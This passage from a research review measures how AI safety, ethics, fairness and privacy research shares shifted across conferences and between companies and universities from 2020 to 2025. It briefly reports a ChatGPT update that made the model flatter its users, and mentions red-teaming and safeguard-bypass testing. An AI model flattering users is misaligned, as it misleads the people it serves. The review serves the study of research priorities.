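| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Ethics grew from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, but stayed between 5% and 7% of all accepted papers. Safety overtook ethics in 2025.

A change in the mix of conferences can't explain this. The machine learning conferences published 76% of the papers in 2020 and 77% in 2025, and the ethics conferences published about 2% in both years.

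The two models that Silva compared put 85% of papers in the same broad subject group (kappa 0.83), so the broad subject labels look fairly reliable. A study author then read the titles and abstracts for 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 96 cases (73%).

The first pass did worse. In 30 disagreements about whether to keep a paper, the author sided with the original label 12 times. In the other 18, the model had kept a paper it should have dropped, such as one about bias in the statistical sense. The second pass was meant to catch such mistakes.

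These checks can miss errors that both models make. The models followed the same instructions, so a poor definition could cause the same error in both, and the author didn't review papers on which the two models agreed.

The size of the increase also depends on the second pass, where the two models agreed less about which papers to keep. According to Silva, this pass lowered safety's share by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points each year. With those points added back, safety rises from 2–2.5% of papers in 2020 to about 8% in 2025, a three- to fourfold increase, compared with a 13-fold increase using only the confirmed papers. Safety's share grew quickly by either measure, but the multiple is very sensitive to the small 2020 share.

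### Did fairness research shrink?

Fairness lost relative weight without shrinking. Silva reports that it stayed near 40% of ethics papers throughout the period, while privacy stayed near 22%. Applying these percentages to the yearly totals gives rough figures for each subject:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness papers | about 130 | about 490 |
| Fairness as a share of all accepted papers | 1.8% | 2.4% |
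| Fairness as a share of ethics and safety papers | 36% | 19% |
| Privacy papers | about 70 | about 270 |
| Privacy as a share of all accepted papers | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Privacy as a share of ethics and safety papers | 20% | 11% |

The number of fairness papers nearly quadrupled, and their share of all papers at the conferences rose slightly. But safety grew so much faster that fairness fell from over a third of the combined total to under a fifth. Someone who follows only safety and ethics research could easily think researchers were abandoning fairness.

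The number of ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69, but their share of ethics research stayed at 5–7%. Their share of ethics and safety papers combined fell from about 5% to 3%.

Silva's figures show little sign that fairness research moved into safety under a different name, for example as tests for "harmful" outputs. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 10.6% of safety abstracts in 2020–2022 and 11.3% in 2023–2025. Ethics research didn't move to specialist conferences either, as the proportion of ethics papers at the three ethics conferences fell from 40% to 32% between the same two periods.

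The balance between fairness and privacy varies by conference. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML were about privacy, while those at FAccT and AIES covered a wider range of subjects, including governance and public participation. A study limited to NeurIPS and ICML would therefore overstate the importance of privacy across all ten conferences.

### What changed within frontier safety?

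In 2020, more than half of the frontier safety papers were about understanding models. By 2025, most were about attacking models, testing them or controlling their behaviour. Silva links this change to the spread of chatbots. The table shows approximate numbers of papers, calculated from the study's percentages, and the last row covers all remaining papers.

| Subjects | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
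| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 (56%) | 417 (33%) |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations | 6 (18%) | 769 (60%) |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of how capable AI systems would reason and act) | 6 (18%) | 8 (0.6%) |
| Scalable oversight, multi-agent safety, policy and other subjects | 3 (9%) | 88 (7%) |

Interpretability's share of safety papers fell, even though it had about 22 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020 and rose from 0.3% to 2.1% of everything the conferences accepted. The number of papers on agent foundations barely changed, although Silva writes that the subject "almost disappeared". Its share fell because the rest of the field grew.

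RLHF belongs mainly to alignment training, in the second row. Silva doesn't give yearly figures for alignment training alone, so we can't tell how much of the row's growth came from RLHF. Over the six years, the row's two largest subjects were red-teaming, with 422 papers, and alignment training, with 398.

Scalable oversight's share of safety research has grown little, if at all, since 2020. It is one of the subjects in the last row, which together made up only 7% of the papers in 2025. Its share could have grown only if it was tiny in 2020 or if the other subjects in the row shrank.

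The 2020 percentages are based on only 34 papers, so a few papers can change them a lot. Reclassifying five interpretability papers under another subject would lower interpretability's share by about 15 percentage points.

### How definitions affect the trend in robustness

Robustness is the hardest of the six subjects to follow over time. Silva's safety class includes attacks on language models but not the robustness of narrower systems, such as image classifiers. This exclusion lowers robustness's measured share of safety research and can make robustness research appear to grow when it hasn't.

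Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers published 100 robustness papers in 2020 and another 100 in 2025. Of these, 10 of the 2020 papers and 60 of the 2025 papers were about language models, and the rest were about image classifiers. Under Silva's definitions, the number of robustness papers counted as safety would have increased sixfold, although the total number of robustness papers did not change.

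Silva's comparison with an earlier classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller shows how much the results depend on the definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller counted robustness as safety whether or not the system was highly capable. Of 1,882 papers they had labelled as safety, Silva's method put 27% in safety, 31% in reliability, 32% in general machine learning and the rest in ethics. The two classifications agreed much better on ethics, where Silva's method kept 81% of the papers Roytburg and Miller had put in that class.

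The AI Safety Research Tracker, described in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, has figures for total safety research very close to Silva's: 1.5% of papers in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. The tracker's share then rises to 8.3% in 2026. The similarity is weak confirmation because both studies use almost the same four classes and closely related DeepSeek models. They also cover many of the same papers, since the tracker's three conferences account for 59% of the papers in Silva's study.

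The two studies disagree, however, about which safety subject was largest in the early years. In the tracker, robustness to hostile inputs was the largest until interpretability overtook it in 2023, whereas in Silva's data interpretability already made up most safety papers in 2020. The exclusion of narrow systems may explain part of the difference. There were also so few safety papers in those years that a few borderline decisions could determine which subject came first.

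### Do arXiv and Stanford's counts agree?

ArXiv gives a partly different view because it includes preprints that no conference has accepted. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers research on the limitations of large language models from 2022 to early 2025. Its initial set contained almost 250,000 papers, with about 227,000 from arXiv, most of the rest from language processing conferences, and some from ICLR.

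The researchers first used 90 keywords to remove papers unrelated to language models. They then had a Llama model rate each remaining abstract from 0 to 5 for how much it discussed the limitations of language models. On 445 papers that people also rated, the model's ratings matched human ratings almost as closely as human ratings matched each other (a weighted kappa of 0.74 against 0.75).

On arXiv, attention shifted towards security risks, alignment failures, hallucinations and two more technical topics. The mix of topics at the conferences stayed fairly stable. The researchers sorted the 14,648 papers that scored at least 3 into topics, using one method that assigned each paper to at most one topic and another that allowed several.

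This supports part of Silva's account. The shares of security and alignment also grew on arXiv as researchers turned to chatbots. But the mix of subjects at language conferences stayed stable, which suggests that the change was uneven.

Under the first grouping method, social bias was the largest topic among arXiv papers on limitations over the whole period, at 17%, just ahead of security risks at 16%. These figures combine more than three years, so the share for bias could still have fallen towards the end.

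The study doesn't cover fairness or robustness in other kinds of AI, because its keyword filter would exclude work such as a paper on bias in a traditional credit-scoring system. Its "alignment" topic is also narrower than alignment research as a whole, because a paper presenting a better form of RLHF might contain little about the limitations of language models.

Stanford's AI Index counts responsible AI papers at leading conferences each year, but these counts don't help track individual subjects. In Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), the total rises from 992 papers in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024, an increase of 29%. The academic research section of Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) covers the number of publications and where they came from.

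Responsible AI may have lost share in 2024, even though the number of papers on it reached a new high. Silva's ten conferences accepted 35% more papers in 2024 than in 2023. If the conferences in Stanford's count grew at the same rate, responsible AI's share of accepted papers fell slightly.

### What changed at companies?

Of the researchers discussed so far, only Strauss and colleagues chart the number of papers on each safety subject by year and relate the result to a sector. Their chart may cover academia and industry together, and they don't provide a separate one for universities.

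Company research on alignment and on testing and evaluation accelerated after 2020, assuming the chart covers only companies. Policy and governance remained a low priority, as did the risks of products already in use. Research on AI agents was scarce, even though companies had begun to develop many more of them. The study describes these trends without giving yearly numbers, so we can't calculate how many percentage points each subject gained or lost.

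The evidence that companies lost interest in bias is weaker. Under fractional counting, the five companies together published fewer than ten papers a year on ethics and bias, so a change of a few papers could look like a trend.

"Fading" could also mean that companies published fewer papers on bias, or that they published the same number while their alignment research grew. They may also have continued the work as research on a model's personality. In that case, newer papers could count as alignment while older ones on the same problem counted as ethics and bias.

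The researchers also point to early OpenAI work on how its models behaved and affected society after release, and argue that the company's focus later shifted. Some of their examples, including a paper on the social impacts of language models, date from 2019. Their dataset starts in January 2020, so it can't show a decline from 2019 levels.

The dataset ends in March 2025, so a bar for 2025 covers only three months. A lower bar for bias in 2025 wouldn't by itself show that companies had reduced their research, and comparing citations would be even less fair to recent papers.

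The total number of generative AI papers may also have fallen. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a decline between 2023 and 2024 at several institutions, steepest at Google DeepMind. Since Google DeepMind wrote most of the five companies' papers, a drop in its output could change the companies' average mix of subjects even if no company changed its own priorities.

### Why can't a field-wide trend show what each sector did?

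The same problem arises when we combine companies and universities. A subject's overall share depends on its share within each sector and on how much of the research each sector publishes:

overall share = company weight × share of company papers + university weight × share of university papers

The weights are the sectors' shares of all safety papers. To keep them simple, suppose that every paper comes from either a company or a university. The following numbers are invented:

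| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' share of all safety papers | 40% | 25% |
| Interpretability's share of company papers | 30% | 40% |
| Interpretability's share of university papers | 10% | 25% |
| Interpretability's share of all safety papers | 18% | 28.75% |

Interpretability's overall share rises by 10.75 percentage points. We can split this into two parts, using the average of the "before" and "after" figures wherever a value changes:

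change within sectors = average company weight × change in company share + average university weight × change in university share

= 0.325 × 10 + 0.675 × 15 ≈ +13.4 points

change in weights = change in company weight × average gap between the company and university shares

= −0.15 × 17.5 ≈ −2.6 points

Academia and industry both turned towards interpretability, which raised its share of papers by 13.4 points. Companies favour the subject more than academia does, but their proportion of all papers fell, which lowered that share by 2.6 points. The overall rise therefore understates how much researchers changed their focus.

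The field-wide trend can even be the opposite of the trend in both sectors. If the weights change as before, but interpretability rises only from 30% to 32% of company papers and from 10% to 11% of university papers, its overall share falls from 18% to about 16%.

Real data also include papers with authors from both sectors. Researchers can split these papers between the sectors by fractional counting or treat them as a third group with its own weight. Both methods require each paper's subject, year and sector. Silva's trends and those of Kostikova and colleagues don't include the sector. The trends in ETO's Almanac have the additional problem that revised data can change the figures between releases.

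We can still use the formula to judge whether a change in weights could explain the fall in interpretability from 56% to 33% of Silva's safety papers. There is some evidence that the weights changed. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had links to known safety organisations or funders, compared with 16% of those from 2026. Not all of these organisations are companies, and nine papers is a tiny sample, but the figures suggest that many newcomers joined the field.

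If the weight of these organisations did fall by 40 percentage points, and what each group studied did not change, interpretability's share of papers would have had to average nearly 60 points higher at these organisations than elsewhere to lower its overall share by 23 points.

A gap that large is unlikely, since interpretability makes up a similar share of the leading companies' safety papers and of safety papers in general. Most of the fall therefore probably reflects a change in what researchers within each group studied. The conference data don't show whether that change was greater at companies or at universities.

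## How much company safety research do the datasets miss?

Nobody knows how much company safety research the datasets miss. The known gaps are large enough to change some results for individual subjects, especially for citations, but they probably don't change the finding that universities publish more safety papers overall. Other errors overstate company research by crediting companies with work that universities led.

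### Company work outside scholarly databases

Databases such as OpenAlex often miss research that companies publish only on their own websites. Anthropic published its 2024 study of features inside a language model, one of the best-known results in interpretability, on its own interpretability site. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. Negative results like this are useful to other researchers but can be hard to publish at a conference.

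In 2025, OpenAI explained on its website why an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to the AI Disclosures Project, OpenAI had trusted favourable A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users, over the doubts of its expert testers. It also had no tests for flattery before release. The explanation is relevant to research on how training on user feedback goes wrong, but it isn't a paper. Anthropic's 2025 report on misuse of its Claude models is a similar case. It covered recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake social media accounts.

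Leaving out system cards, as Strauss and colleagues did, can also hide company work on fairness and robustness, two of the subjects that universities are said to favour. In its 2024 card for the o1 model, for example, OpenAI reported tests for biased answers, false statements, persuasion and resistance to attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Including system cards would only partly solve the problem, because each card covers many subjects and a study that allows one label per paper would probably put it under testing and evaluation.

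The datasets also miss research that companies keep to themselves. ETO warns that companies may never publish or even write up some of their research, and that it has no way of knowing how much of this work exists. When OpenAI explained the ChatGPT update, it mentioned research on users' emotional reliance on chatbots that hadn't yet become part of its release process. Strauss and colleagues had found no papers on chatbots that lead users to form relationships with them, but OpenAI, at least, was studying the problem.

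### What was missing from OpenAlex?

Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, though many were probably there without being linked to the company. OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers, and Anthropic had posted work on arXiv, such as *Constitutional AI* (2022). But the researchers searched by each institution's ID, so they could find a paper only if OpenAlex had linked it to that institution.

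A dataset that omits a paper undercounts both its subject and its sector. If the dataset includes the paper but omits its Anthropic affiliation, the paper still counts towards its subject, but the companies' share of that subject comes out too low. A paper by Anthropic and Stanford could then be counted as purely academic.

Adding papers from Anthropic's website gave the company 62 papers under fractional counting. These made up 4% of the five companies' generative AI papers and received 7% of their citations. The researchers acknowledge that they probably understate the companies' influence because they didn't search Meta's website. Delaney and colleagues' list also covered Google DeepMind, but the researchers used only its Anthropic and OpenAI papers.

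The most costly gap involved a single paper, OpenAI's 2022 study on RLHF. The dataset contains an earlier version, a post on OpenAI's website, but not the paper's roughly 13,000 citations. Adding them would have these effects:

| | Published figure | With the missing citations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's citations | 17,709 | about 30,700 |
| All five companies' citations | 119,845 | about 132,800 |
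| Companies' share of all citations | 60% | 63% |

The effect on citations to safety research alone would be much greater. The numbers printed on the researchers' chart of safety citations add up to about 29,500 for all eleven institutions, and this paper has nearly half that many. Leaving it out would change a count of papers by one at most.

### What do companies stop their researchers from publishing?

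In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the company blocked some papers entirely, including those with sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad.

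DeepMind replied that the rules prevent wasted effort by telling researchers early what they can publish. It also pointed out that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year (Berkowitz, *Shifting Tides Google DeepMind Reportedly Slows Research Publications to Sharpen Competitive Edge*).

Strauss and colleagues suggest that such restrictions may help explain the steep fall in DeepMind's papers between 2023 and 2024. They also mention the company's move from pure research towards developing Gemini. But output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington, where DeepMind's rules don't apply. Some of the fall may come from the data, since OpenAlex's affiliation records get worse from 2024.

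An embargo also has a limited effect on a count that covers several years. If DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo between January 2020 and March 2025, it would push at most six months of papers past the end of the data. With steady output, that is about a tenth of the company's total, and less if the embargo covers only strategic papers. But papers that the company blocks never appear in any count.

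Many younger companies publish very little research of any kind. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article, describes how John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues studied all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. They found 2,077 papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none. OpenAI received almost 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

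These figures cover all research, so they don't show how much safety work is missing. They also exclude Google, Microsoft and Meta because they are not private start-ups. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, pointed out that many start-ups prefer blog posts and technical reports because peer review can take months or years. Ioannidis's team didn't track those posts and reports. Nur Ahmed, who led the study of corporate responsible AI research, said that drug companies can protect published findings with patents, while AI companies often gain little from disclosure.

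Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish about them, because they were concerned that the findings could reveal trade secrets. Strauss and colleagues describe similar conditions for academics, who often need a company's approval to publish joint research. Such restrictions can lower the counts for universities and nonprofits as well as for companies.

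### Are safety papers affected as much as other papers?

There is no good evidence either way. To find out, we would need to know how many papers researchers at each company proposed, on which subjects, and how many of these the company approved.

Google DeepMind's reported rules seem aimed mainly at work that could help competitors. A paper on whether debate helps human judges reveals less that competitors could use than one on how to train a better model, so the company might approve it more easily. Safety papers can also improve a company's reputation.

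But some safety papers are embarrassing or commercially useful. DeepMind reportedly blocks unfavourable comparisons, which would include a study showing that Gemini is easier to manipulate than a rival. One employee told the *Financial Times* that the company had also stopped a paper revealing vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, because releasing it might have looked hostile. A person close to DeepMind disputed this account, saying that the company publishes work on security flaws after giving the affected developer time to fix them.

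The effect could therefore differ by subject. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies' records of how people use their products may contain evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which could expose the companies to lawsuits. That would give companies a reason to hold back fairness and privacy research on their own products. With RLHF, companies may worry more that a paper would reveal how they train their models. Interpretability papers seem to carry less of either risk, though nobody has measured this. If so, the published record makes companies look more focused on interpretability than they are.

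### Papers credited to the wrong sector

Some errors increase the companies' share. ETO uses whole counting, which gives Google full credit even for a university's paper on which one Google employee only gave advice. The AI Safety Research Tracker lists Google DeepMind as leading fewer than half of the safety papers it links to the company.

Fractional counting reduces this problem, but authors with two affiliations are still hard to classify. Strauss and colleagues give priority to the eleven institutions they chose to study, which can shift credit towards either industry or academia. A University of Toronto professor who also works part-time at Google would count entirely as Google, and a Stanford student who also lists Amazon would count entirely as Stanford.

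People who have worked in more than one place are unusually important in connecting safety researchers. For *What holds AI safety together?*, two doctoral students in social science mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Fewer than 10% of the authors had different affiliations across the papers, but this group made up over 60% of the authors who did most to connect the others. Most had changed jobs in mid-career.

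The students calculated the strength of a link between two institutions from the number of authors each had on a joint paper:

strength of link = ln(1 + authors from A × authors from B)

For a paper with ten authors, an even split between two institutions gives a link strength of ln(26) ≈ 3.3. A nine-to-one split gives ln(10) ≈ 2.3, so a single co-author creates a weaker but still substantial link. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had the most papers of any institutions in the collection, but elite universities were much better connected. The students concluded that the three companies were fairly insular.

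Readers of the study questioned this result. One argued that universities might look so central because of fellowship programmes such as MATS, which pair new researchers with mentors from other institutions. The students agreed this was possible, since fellows may list their university instead of the programme.

Suppose a MATS project has four authors: three fellows and a mentor at Anthropic. If two of the fellows list their universities and the third lists MATS, fractional counting gives universities half the paper, and MATS and Anthropic a quarter each. If all three fellows list universities, their share rises to three-quarters and MATS gets nothing. In either case, the idea may have come from the mentor at Anthropic.

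The same reader said that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding the papers of MATS and similar programmes would enlarge the collection from 200 to 400 or 500. The students had chosen their papers by hand, partly from reading lists popular among safety researchers, so a broader collection could give quite different results.

### How many missing papers would change the conclusions?

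We can test how sensitive the results are to missing papers by adding hypothetical ones to the fractional counts of Strauss and colleagues. Suppose the companies produced 25% more safety papers than were counted (about 64 extra papers) or 50% more (about 128), and that every missing paper was on the same subject. This assumption is deliberately extreme, and the test leaves out any papers missing from the universities' counts.

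For the last of the three results in the table, all the missing papers are about the risks of AI products in everyday use, such as misinformation and medical errors.

| Comparison | Published papers | 25% more company safety papers | 50% more company safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of safety papers | Universities 438, companies 255 | Universities 438, companies 319 | Universities 438, companies 383 |
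| Safety as a share of generative AI papers | Universities 12.2%, companies 16.7% | Universities 12.2%, companies 20.0% | Universities 12.2%, companies 23.1% |
| Everyday risks as a share of generative AI papers | Universities 6.1%, companies 4.4% | Universities 6.1%, companies 8.2% | Universities 6.1%, companies 11.8% |

Universities still have more safety papers than companies in both cases, and companies would need 72% more papers to match them. The claim that companies neglect everyday risks is much weaker, because the result behind it reverses even in the 25% case.

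For a single subject, the calculation is:

new share = (published share + *r*) / (1 + *r*)

A subject on which companies had published nothing would rise to 20% of their safety papers if *r* were 0.25, and to 33% if *r* were 0.5. A subject that began at 10% would rise to 28% or 40%.

The missing papers could easily reverse the universities' lead on ethics and bias, measured by number of papers. The companies may have published anywhere from none to about 45 papers on the subject. With 64 more, ethics and bias would make up between 20% and 34% of their safety research. Universities would need a still higher share to stay ahead, which is unlikely because the eight categories average 12.5% each. But this reversal would require the companies to have more missing papers on bias than they have published.

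The universities' lead in citations on bias is more reliable, because other researchers rarely cite work they can't read. It could still be wrong if the database is missing the record of a famous company paper, as happened with RLHF.

Alignment is different because the companies already lead in citations, and finding more of their papers could only increase that lead. But alignment's share of the companies' papers could fall if all the missing work were on other subjects. The companies' papers would still favor alignment if its share in the datasets was more than 1.25 times the universities' share in the first case, or 1.5 times in the second.

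The missing papers could plausibly be concentrated in one subject. Delaney and colleagues may have missed about seven of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers, equal to 9% of the 80 papers they found from all three companies. That is well below 25%, but it covers only one known gap at one company.

Companies may also hold back other research more than safety research. Safety makes up a larger share of companies' published papers than of universities', but this would not be true of all their research if companies had about 560 unpublished generative AI papers on other subjects, an increase of 36%. Companies would then appear to emphasise safety more only because they were more willing to publish it.

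## Why would universities and companies choose different subjects?

Some of the publication data suggest that universities favour fairness and companies favour work on human feedback, but the reasons aren't clear from the data. One explanation is that companies have more computing power and better access to models. Other explanations include commercial incentives and the influence of researchers' communities and funders. Each explanation predicts different choices of subject, so we can compare the predictions with the evidence.

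### Computing power and access to models

Large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are expensive to buy or rent. If universities can't afford enough GPUs, we expect their researchers to avoid subjects that require large models.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) traced how the gap arose, using a dataset of 650 notable models. In the early 2010s, academic laboratories produced about 65% of the models that required the most computing power for their time. By the early 2020s, they produced only about 10%. Companies alone released 16 of the 23 models from 2022 with more than a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and universities alone released one. Academics increasingly studied models that companies had released for free, such as Google's BERT.

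The researchers also found that universities wrote a smaller share of the papers in fields whose abstracts used more words related to computing power. This is weaker evidence, because the words included "GPT" and "parameters", which may appear only because a paper is about language models.

University researchers still have little computing power. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. A US pilot programme that shares AI resources supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to develop a permanent version.

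However, four GPUs are enough for a lot of published research. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 5,889 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, all on large, general-purpose models. The median paper used four GPUs. The number varied little between academia and industry, or between subjects such as security and explainable AI. Only research on pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge collection of data, used significantly more.

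RLHF comes after pre-training, so many RLHF experiments are probably within a university's means. This would help explain why so many researchers outside the frontier companies now publish on it. The figures on GPU use are rough, though, because only about 17% of papers gave a GPU count. For 140 papers, the researchers could compare that count with the first author's own account, and 46% of these authors had used more GPUs than their paper stated.

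Only the developers of the most capable models can freely retrain them with RLHF, and they can also collect feedback from millions of users. If computing power and access explain the choice of subjects, companies should lead in the most influential RLHF research, but not necessarily in the number of papers. This fits the evidence fairly well.

For interpretability research, access to a model's internals can matter more than computing power. Anyone can send questions to a closed model such as Claude and read its answers, but outsiders can't see the computations that produce them. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, publish the trained parameters, so researchers can run these models themselves and examine their internal activity.

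Open-weight models are now common in research. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models. Among the 2026 papers, 87% of those that used several model families used an open-weight one, compared with 44% of those that used only one family. Papers that used several families are more likely to be AI research than applications in other fields.

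Interpretability researchers often choose small models even when larger ones are available. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) recorded the largest open-weight model used in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 61% used only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%. The team suspected that the difficulty of running large models was part of the reason, and built a service that lets researchers write an experiment on an ordinary computer and run it on a shared large model.

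These results fit the prediction that companies will have a smaller lead in interpretability than in RLHF on large models. But some researchers may prefer small models because they are easier to understand. The study also doesn't separate universities from companies, so it can't show that universities use smaller models.

Limited access could also lead universities to study fairness and robustness. A researcher who can't see inside a closed model can still test whether it gives different advice to men and women, or whether a strange prompt defeats its safeguards. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) reports that 48% of the papers in its collection from the era of large language models used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

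Computing power can't explain why companies would do less fairness research, though, because much of this research needs little of it.

### Commercial incentives

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies study what makes their products more useful and neglect what could lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost sales. By this reasoning, companies would study RLHF because it makes chatbots better at following instructions, and would neglect fairness because a study showing that a company's model ranks Black job applicants lower could become evidence in court. The researchers also point out that companies' risk reports mostly discuss people who misuse AI deliberately, even though the companies' pursuit of profit may cause comparable harm.

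This explanation supports the rest of the common claim less well. Privacy and robustness are valuable in a product. A hospital won't want a cloud service that leaks patient records, and a carmaker can't sell a car that fails to detect pedestrians in fog. If commercial incentives determine what companies study, we should expect companies to do a lot of research on both. Strauss and colleagues themselves attribute Google DeepMind's privacy and security research to its commercial interests.

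Research on some subjects can both improve a product and create legal risk. False statements by chatbots, for example, annoy customers and have already caused trouble in court cases. Companies nevertheless published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate in Strauss and colleagues' data. Their wish to improve products seems to have outweighed their fear of liability. But if we can attribute a high number of papers to product value and a low number to legal risk, the explanation could fit almost any result. To test it, we would need to rate each subject's product value and legal risk before counting the papers.

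Commercial incentives don't obviously favour interpretability or scalable oversight, at least in the short term, but companies may have other reasons to publish on these subjects. Besiroglu and colleagues note that companies publish research to attract staff, impress investors and prevent rivals from patenting an idea. Companies may also expect to need these methods to control future products.

Some evidence suggests that critical research is riskier for company employees than for tenured professors, who have more protection. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. One of its Google authors reportedly lost their job over it in 2020, before it was published. One case can't show how often this happens, and many such disputes may never become public.

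Research on deployed AI is scarce at universities too. The topics that Strauss and colleagues searched for made up only 6% of the universities' generative AI papers, compared with 4% of the companies'. This suggests that fear of liability isn't the main reason for the scarcity, because universities should otherwise publish much more of this research than companies do. A lack of data may hold universities back. Companies can see how people use their products, which safety incidents occur and how a model's answers vary between groups of users. Outside researchers mostly have to rely on press reports, public tests and small collections of conversations.

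### Research communities and funders

Researchers may also choose subjects that they and their colleagues already care about. Concern about catastrophic risk helped shape the agendas of some AI companies, while AI ethics grew largely out of studies of systems already in use, such as facial recognition and credit scoring. If so, we would expect frontier companies to favour alignment, scalable oversight and some kinds of interpretability, even when these subjects have no immediate commercial value.

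Strauss and colleagues argue that the ideas of the community concerned with catastrophic AI risk influenced companies first and universities later, through centres such as Stuart Russell's at Berkeley. According to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, this community drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Its ideas spread through careers advice, online forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, these researchers built their own institutions largely outside academia.

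People may also choose employers who share their concerns. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about the prospect of AI systems automating AI research. Academics described their own culture as sceptical, and participants from the leading companies said that "deep believers" often left academia for these companies. If so, some company researchers may have chosen their subject before joining.

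Funding is a related explanation, but grants alone don't explain how much attention interpretability receives. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. But grants don't include what companies spend on their own staff, so total spending on interpretability could be far higher.

Public funders may have more influence on universities. Hao and colleagues identified the type of funder for 998 papers, and about 85% of these acknowledged government money. Allen and Taufer warn that academics who need grants for promotion may study what is easiest to fund instead of what they think is most important. Companies also helped fund 29% of the papers, so they may influence what universities study without employing the researchers.

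### How separate are the safety and ethics communities?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model removed irrelevant results, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The researchers then gave each paper a score:

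safety score = safety keyword matches / (safety keyword matches + ethics keyword matches)

A paper scores 1 if it is purely about safety and 0 if it is purely about ethics. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 in between. The researchers scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written together.

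In this network, 83.1% of ties were between members of the same community. Since the two communities are similar in size, we would expect about half if researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to community. Roytburg and Miller used randomised versions of the network to confirm that chance was very unlikely to explain the result.

The 83.1% figure makes the communities look more separate than they are, because 51% of the authors in the network had matched both safety and ethics keywords. The published percentages fit together exactly if every tie joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. Unless that is a coincidence, Roytburg and Miller either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the figure describes fewer than half of the authors in the network.

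Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few people connect the safety and ethics communities. They found that 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher passed through the best-connected 5% of authors. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration arises because a few authors have many co-authors, which is common in science. The share of safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other is better evidence of separation. It was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

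Roytburg and Miller classified papers by research community rather than by the authors' affiliations, so a fairness paper from IBM counts as ethics and an alignment paper from Berkeley counts as safety. We also can't simply treat safety as the companies' side, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI appear on at most about 10% of the frontier safety papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker. Most safety researchers at the main conferences must therefore work elsewhere. Roytburg and Miller also count robustness as safety, although people usually associate it with universities.

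If communities matter more than sectors, there should be large differences within each sector, and there are some signs of this. Unlike most other companies, IBM, Google and Microsoft publish responsible AI research at rates close to those of elite universities. Berkeley has long had a centre devoted to alignment. Nobody has yet measured whether a researcher's community predicts their subject better than their employer does.

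### How often do universities and companies work together?

A lack of collaboration could keep a difference in subjects going, though it can't create one by itself. Researchers who never meet can't easily take up each other's problems or share data.

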